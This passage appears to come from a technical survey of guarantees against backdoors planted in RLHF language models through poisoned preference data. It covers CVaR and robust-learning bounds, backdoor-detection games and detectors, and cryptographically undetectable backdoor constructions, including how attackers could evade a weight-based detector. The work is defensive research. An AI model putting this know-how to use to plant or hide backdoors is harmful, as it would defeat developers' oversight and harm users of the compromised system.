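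Balcan and colleagues also prove that the abstentions are unavoidable. If two classifiers differ on at most a share $2\eta$ of the clean data and one of them is correct, an attacker can make it impossible to tell which one is. Suppose the class contains the true classifier and a copy that errs only on triggered inputs. If the share $p of inputs that contain the trigger is at most $2\eta$, an attacker can force any learner with this guarantee to abstain on all of them. At $\eta = 1\%$, this applies to every trigger that appears in at most 2% of inputs.

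A large network can represent so many exceptions that the learner might have to abstain on nearly every input. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) points out that the guarantee becomes vacuous for such flexible classes and proposes a regularized version that can still give useful answers. It also notes that retraining for every test input is generally impractical.

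### Bounding the worst share of inputs

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) deals with groups of inputs instead of single ones. For a loss, it is the highest average over any set of inputs with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\Delta) = \max_{G:\,P(G) \geq \alpha} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x) \mid x \in G\big].$$

The formal definition can also count part of an input's probability, which matters only if individual inputs are common. Nobody has to name the groups, because the maximum covers all of them.

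Every average-case guarantee implies a bound on CVaR. Dividing by the group's probability, as in the step from $B$ to $B/p$, shows that the average loss in any group with probability at least $\alpha$ is at most $B/\alpha$. With $B = 0.05$, this bound doesn't limit the loss when $\alpha$ is 5% or less.

A theorem that bounds CVaR directly by some value $C$ can give a stronger guarantee. If the trigger appears in at least a share $\alpha$ of prompts, the average triggered loss is at most $C$. If it appears in a smaller share $p$, we can add ordinary prompts to the triggered ones until the group has probability $\alpha$. The triggered prompts then make up a share $p/\alpha$ of the group, so their average loss is at most $\alpha C/p$. With $C = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the average loss is at most 0.05 for a trigger found in 1% of prompts and at most 0.5 for one found in 0.1%. At 0.05% and below,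 the theorem gives no useful limit. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 in the running example, $\alpha$ would have to be one in a million.

Such a small $\alpha$ makes Ni and Lai's bound much looser. It multiplies the corruption penalty by a million and the part that remains with clean data, which grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, by 1,000.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to train language models. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, risk-averse RLHF maximizes the average reward over the worst $\alpha$ share of responses rather than over all of them. This may reduce rare failures that the reward model scores low. But a backdoored reward model gives the attacker's responses high scores on triggered prompts, so they don't count among the worst and training doesn't discourage them.

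*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lets developers apply a risk measure to prompts, sampled responses, groups of annotators, or the competing responses against which they judge the policy. Applying it to prompts or sampled responses changes the course of training but not the optimal policy at any given prompt. Applying it to annotator groups does change the optimum, which could help an attacker, because a few hostile annotators who consistently prefer harmful answers when a prompt contains the trigger may look like a minority whose wishes the model has neglected. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results across held-out categories of harm, without a significant drop in how often annotators would prefer the model's responses. These results are useful evidence about subgroups, but the categories are far broader than a secret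 trigger.

### Groups and shifts named in advance

A developer who names the groups of interest can ask for a bound on each one, as in Tosh and Hsu's multi-group learning. If "prompts that contain SUDO" is on the list, a bound for that group limits the average triggered loss, however rare the word is. Proving a useful bound still requires honest data from the group. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies classifiers that have to treat protected groups fairly. It shows that an attacker can sometimes make every learner unfair to a group, however much data the learner has, and that the damage tends to be worse for smaller groups. Prompts that contain a trigger word form a very small group if almost no honest annotator uses the word.

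Distributionally robust guarantees instead bound the average loss for every input distribution within some distance of $\rho$, and what they imply about a trigger depends on the distance. Suppose nature or an attacker may replace any share $\delta$ of prompts with other prompts. If the average loss stays below $C$ whatever the replacements are, it does so when they are all copies of a single prompt $x$, so

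$$\delta\,\Delta(x) \leq C \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Delta(x) \leq C/\delta \;\text{ at every } x.$$

With $C = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10\%$, no prompt can lose more than 0.5. This is equivalent to a pointwise guarantee and just as hard to prove. The data provide no information about prompts unlike any in the dataset unless the developer assumes some connection between those prompts and the ones in the dataset, such as shared features. If the shift can only make existing prompts up to $1/\alpha$ times as common, the guarantee reduces to CVaR and has the same limits for rare triggers.

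### Judging every prompt with the trigger added

A developer can also declare a family $F$ of changes that an attacker might make to an input, such as adding a word at the end. Manoj and Blum define the adversarial loss of a classifier $h$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{f \in F}\, \mathbf{1}\{h(f(x)) \neq y\}\Big].$$

The family $F$ includes leaving the input unchanged. Each ordinary input counts as an error if any change in $F$ would make the classifier fail, so failures caused by the trigger count in full even if no ordinary input contains it. For a policy, a bound of $B$ on the average of $\max_{f \in F} \Delta(f(x))$ would mean that ordinary prompts with the trigger added also lose at most $B$ on average. The developer in the running example could then use 0.05 as the bound on average loss for triggered prompts, without dividing by $p$. An attacker might still find a rare topic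 on which the trigger works every time.

Adversarial training, which minimizes this loss on the training set, can reveal a backdoor. Suppose $F$ includes the attacker's trigger. To get a low loss, the classifier must label clean spam "spam" even after the trigger is added, but the poisoned items, which carry the same trigger, are labeled "not spam". If there are enough poisoned items and the class isn't too flexible, no classifier in it can fit both, and the training loss stays high. If the loss is low, the classifier is robust to every change in $F$. Manoj and Blum checked this on images of handwritten digits. The adversarial training loss rose with the share of poisoned items, and classifiers with a low training loss also had a low adversarial loss on test images.

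They also prove that learning a classifier with a low adversarial loss is nearly equivalent to filtering out the poisoned items. Suppose at most a third of the items are poisoned. Suppose also that a filter keeps nearly all the clean items, and that some classifier has a low adversarial loss on the data that remains. The filter may miss some poisoned items, but most of the remaining items are clean, so a classifier that does well on the remaining data must also do well on the clean items. With enough clean data, it will also do well on new inputs with any change in $F$.

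In the other direction, a robust classifier can be used to build a filter, because it disagrees with the false labels on poisoned items. The proof assumes that at most a sixth of the items are poisoned and that the learning algorithm tolerates twice the actual share. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their analysis. A developer therefore can't expect a robust learning algorithm to avoid the problem of identifying poisoned data, since any such algorithm would also solve it. The equivalence concerns what the data make possible, and it extends to computing time only if the developer can minimize the adversarial loss efficiently, as for linear classifiers with suitably simple families of changes.

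The theorems assume that the learner knows $F$, that no change in $F$ alters the correct label, and that some classifier in the class labels clean data perfectly. They also require the adversarial loss to have a finite VC dimension, which it can lack even when the original class has one.

Preference data violate the assumption of perfect labels. In the running example, a filter that discarded every comparison whose label contradicts the true reward would remove more than 26,000 honest comparisons along with the attacker's. A developer would have to examine groups of comparisons instead. If 1,000 comparisons share an odd phrase and nearly all their labels favour the worse response, honest noise probably isn't the cause.

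### What the developer has to specify

The table shows what a bound of 0.05 of each kind would imply for a trigger found in one prompt in a million, assuming the developer has proved that bound for a stated share of corrupted preference data.

| Quantity bounded by 0.05 | What the developer must specify besides the corrupted share | Limit on the average triggered loss |
|---|---|---|
| average loss when the attacker knows the input | the class of models and the ordinary input distribution | none |
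| average over the worst share $\alpha$ of prompts | $\alpha$ | 0.05 if $\alpha$ is one in a million, none if it is 0.002% or more |
| average within each named group | the list of groups | 0.05 if prompts with this trigger are on the list |
| average over prompts after the worst change in $F$ | the family $F$ | 0.05 on ordinary prompts with the trigger added, if $F$ includes that change |

Choosing $F$ for text is difficult. If it contains every string of ten printable characters that someone could add to the end of a prompt, each prompt has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ versions, and the developer needs a way to bound the worst case without trying every version. Some of those strings also change which response is right, for instance by adding "in French", which the theorems don't allow.

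The family may also miss the trigger. Published experiments have used a secret word, a common question, a date and a file path as triggers, and an attacker who knows which changes the developer has declared can choose a trigger outside that set. A family of changes to ordinary prompts may never produce the unusual inputs that edge-case backdoors target.

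## Guarantees that a triggered input will be detected

Every guarantee so far limits how badly the policy can respond. A developer might instead accept that the policy may contain a backdoor and ask for a detector that flags triggered prompts as they arrive, so the system can withhold the response. The developer would then not need to list in advance how an attacker might change a prompt.

### A game with a random trigger

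Christiano and colleagues judge detectors by a game involving functions with two possible outputs, such as "comply" and "refuse". In this game, they count an altered function as backdoored if it differs from the original at the trigger input and on at most a share $\tau$ of ordinary inputs.

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from some class.
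2. Chance draws the trigger input $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class that is a valid backdoor for $x^*$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to tell which.

The defender can read the function they receive and run it on random inputs from $D$, but has no uncorrupted labels and no clean model for comparison. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The rules don't cover training data, so the attacker may have produced $f^*$ by poisoning the data, editing weights or any other method.

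If the attacker could pick the trigger, the defender might do no better than guess. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that work like combination locks, each of which opens for exactly one code. Suppose the attacker knows $x^*$ before choosing $f$. They choose the lock that opens for $x^*$ as the original, then swap it for one that opens for some other random code. The defender receives the second lock and $x^*$, an unrelated code that doesn't open it. An unaltered lock with a random code looks the same, so no test can distinguish the two cases, even though the original and altered locks differ on only two codes.

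The attacker wins here by making the original function $f$ unusual at $x^*$, so that the altered function looks normal there. If $x^*$ is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to $f$, then $f$ is unlikely to be unusual at $x^*$, and the defender can treat unusual behaviour there as a sign of tampering.

### Why rarity helps the defender

With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that any detector can guarantee is

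$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\tau)\big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Average-case guarantees become less useful as the trigger becomes rarer, but this guarantee improves, because a smaller $\tau$ leaves the attacker less room.

The detector retrains and votes, much like the learner of Hanneke and colleagues, but it learns from the suspect function instead of the training data. It draws about $1/(5\tau)$ random inputs and labels them with the suspect function's outputs. A learning algorithm trains on these examples and predicts the output at the input under test. The detector repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output at that input.

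Each sample is so small that, with a probability of at least 80%, it contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The learner then sees only the original's behaviour. With $m$ examples, it mispredicts a random input with a probability of at most about $d/m$, and $x^*$ is a random input because chance picked it. Most votes therefore recover $f(x^*)$, which differs from $f^*(x^*)$. With the constants from the proof, the detector wrongly flags at most $10d\tau$ of ordinary inputs and misses at most about $20d\tau$ of triggers. (The full version of Christiano and colleagues' paper adds a detector that does no retraining. It picks a function at random, strongly favouring those that agree with the suspect, and does as well up to a logarithmic factor.)

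For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\tau$ of one in a million, these rates are 1% and 2%. On a service that handles ten million prompts a day, 1% could mean 100,000 false alarms, while only ten prompts would contain the running example's trigger by accident. A large network's VC dimension is also far higher than 1,000, typically at least its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the bound is better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 billion, and each round of retraining would then need six billion inputs.

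### When the attacker chooses the trigger

The miss rate is an average over triggers drawn from $D$, so the detector may miss every trigger in some small set of inputs. A smaller $\tau$ doesn't solve this, because an attacker who plants the behaviour on a share $p$ of ordinary inputs needs a $\tau$ of at least $p$. The proven miss rate of $20d\tau$ is then larger than $p$, so the detector could miss every triggered input.

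An attacker who poisons comparisons chooses the trigger. They could pick a password at random, which seems closer to the game, but prompts containing it would be unlike anything drawn from $D$, and the learner's error bound covers only inputs from $D$.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker chooses the input $x^*$ but not the distribution. Its method corrects the output without trying to detect anything. If the true answers follow a linear function, for example, the answer at $x^*$ can be worked out from the answers at other points. The method queries the suspect model at random points, each of which looks like an ordinary input on its own, and combines the results. It never queries the model at $x^*$, so the model's behaviour there doesn't matter. The method requires the true answers to be close to a linear, polynomial or similarly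 simple function, and the right response to a prompt is unlikely to follow one.

### Detectors that run in reasonable time

The optimal detector uses a learning algorithm that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a faster algorithm can replace it if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy. Detection is then also efficient, provided that $\tau$ is small enough.

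The reverse doesn't hold, because functions can be safe from backdoors even when nobody can learn them efficiently. One example is a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find a valid backdoor because no two functions in the collection are similar enough for one to serve as a backdoored version of the other.

Decision trees give a more natural case in which detection is easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions, and the detector flags any input that takes unusually many questions. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, and $x^*$ takes $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one. The two trees give different outputs on every input with the same answers as $x^*$ to all those questions, and these make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs.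 If $\tau$ is one in a billion, $a+b$ must be at least 30, so $x^*$ takes at least 15 questions in one of the trees. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 3% of random inputs take that many, so $x^*$ probably does so in the altered tree. Flagging every input that takes 15 or more questions in the altered tree catches at least 97% of triggers, with false alarms on at most 3% of ordinary inputs.

This detector needs no retraining because it examines how the function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues would like similar detectors for other kinds of model, but have few examples. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can represent essentially any practical computation. The attacker changes the output at $x^*$ and then obfuscates the circuit,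 rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another circuit with the same behaviour.

### Installing a trigger amounts to learning it

The attacker in that proof writes the altered function directly, but an attacker who only poisons data has to rely on the developer's training algorithm to produce it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't create a trigger that is easy to install but too hard for the developer to learn.

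Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. This rule may be more complicated than a single word, so that blocking one triggered input doesn't block the rest. Kaneko considers attacks in which the rule reaches the model only through labels. The attacker supplies a list $S$ of inputs drawn from some distribution, each labelled with $V(x)$, and nothing else in training depends on the rule. Let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the resulting model, and let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the planted behaviour at $x$. Now define

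$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big).$$

Flagging every input that activates the backdoor gives a detector for the trigger. It misses triggered inputs exactly as often as the backdoor fails to activate on them, and raises false alarms as often as the backdoor activates without the trigger. A developer with as many labelled inputs from the same distribution can run the same training and get a detector that is just as likely to be accurate.

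The developer can therefore learn any rule that training can install, using the same number of examples. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, perhaps because it depends on a secret cryptographic key, training on labels can't install it. An attacker can't get around this by hiding the key in the model's weights, because the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

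The proof also preserves the error rate on triggered inputs separately, so the rarity of those inputs doesn't lower it. A bound on the overall error would be much less useful, because with the running example's trigger, a detector that never flags anything is wrong on only one ordinary prompt in a million.

Kaneko remarks that the argument covers RLHF if the poisoned comparisons can be computed efficiently from the labelled list. Rando and Tramèr's attack meets this condition because the attacker simply marks the harmful response as better wherever $V(x) = 1$. "Train" then stands for the whole pipeline, from comparisons through the reward model to the policy, and $B$ checks whether the policy complies. However, an attacker under epsilon-corruption can also tailor the prompts and responses to a secret key, so that their distribution differs from that of later inputs. Kaneko's definition excludes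 this, although no known poisoning attack does this to make a trigger cryptographically hard to learn.

### Where the triggered examples would come from

The theorem assumes that the developer has labelled triggered examples that represent how the attacker will use the trigger. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, but for a rare trigger it is the main problem. To collect 1,000 triggered prompts, as many as the poisoned comparisons in the running example, the developer would need about a billion ordinary prompts, or a hundred days of traffic at ten million a day. Someone would also have to recognise the triggered prompts, and those that contain the trigger by accident may look nothing like the attacker's.

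The developer has 1,000 triggered examples in the training data but doesn't know which they are, and finding them would require solving the filtering problem.

Kaneko's experiments test what happens once examples are available, using supervised fine-tuning on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender get the same number of examples. In one test, the prompts were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a large number in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's detectors reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides scored about 50%, no better than chance. The models had memorized many of the poisoned examples without learning the rule.

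Kaneko also obtained examples from the backdoored model by searching for strings that made the planted response more likely. This worked nearly as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two secret strings, but mostly failed when the trigger required ten at once. The search used the exact wording of the planted response, which a developer normally wouldn't know.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. It prompts a suspect model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text the model produces under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. These models had learned the backdoor by imitating example answers. A policy trained by RLHF is not trained to reproduce the text of the comparisons, so it may reveal less.

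*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from the weights alone, which ranked an exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The statistic still worked when the attacker froze the layers it is computed from, so that training couldn't change them. Attackers could defeat it by freezing more layers and filling the frozen ones with substitute weights, but this destroyed the backdoor about half the time, and an attacker who only writes preference comparisons can't freeze layers or substitute weights.

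A detector can also work without any triggered examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then measure the remaining difference between the two. As in Christiano and colleagues' retraining, the copy cannot learn the backdoor. Two of the suspect models had backdoors planted through poisoned preference data. On triggered prompts, the difference was 65 and 95 standard deviations above its mean on harmless prompts, compared with 8 and 6 on related prompts without the trigger.

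Haselhorst and colleagues' method can't find an arbitrary secret string in advance, but a detector that checks prompts as they arrive doesn't need to. The detector does need a clean model to start from, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating the detector as a safety certificate. They give no bound on how often it would miss a trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls training can do things that a data poisoner can't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell customers a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of an application.

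The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would require forging a signature, so testing the model's outputs is not a practical way to find the backdoor. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the added component.

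The second construction removes that weakness for certain simple networks whose first-layer weights are random. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all the weights and training data. Adding the secret key to an input flips the network's answer.

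Neither construction poisons data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning would be detectable, because statistical tests can already pick up its traces. Later work also assumes more control than a data poisoner has. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies the finished model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but doesn't fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone with access to the weights.

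### What helps against poisoned comparisons

If poisoned comparisons are the only threat, the developer controls the training code, the random numbers and the starting weights, so the attacker can't plant cryptographically undetectable backdoors of this kind. They are a concern again if the starting weights come from someone the developer doesn't trust. Further training may not remove them, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to build a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

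Kaneko's detection theorem is more useful to this developer than Christiano and colleagues' because it applies to triggers the attacker chose and to networks of any size, as long as the model learns the rule from labels. Christiano and colleagues' detector needs no triggered examples, but its guarantee requires a random trigger and a much simpler class of models.

This guarantee becomes useful after the attacker has started to use the backdoor. If the attacker sends 1,000 triggered prompts and somebody notices the harmful responses, the logs contain about as many triggered examples as the attacker planted. The developer can train a detector on them and block later prompts that follow the same rule, even if their wording is new. For a trigger as simple as "SUDO", a few examples would probably be enough. But neither theorem guarantees that a detector will flag the first triggered prompt, and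 the attacker may need only one if the model is an agent with access to a customer database.
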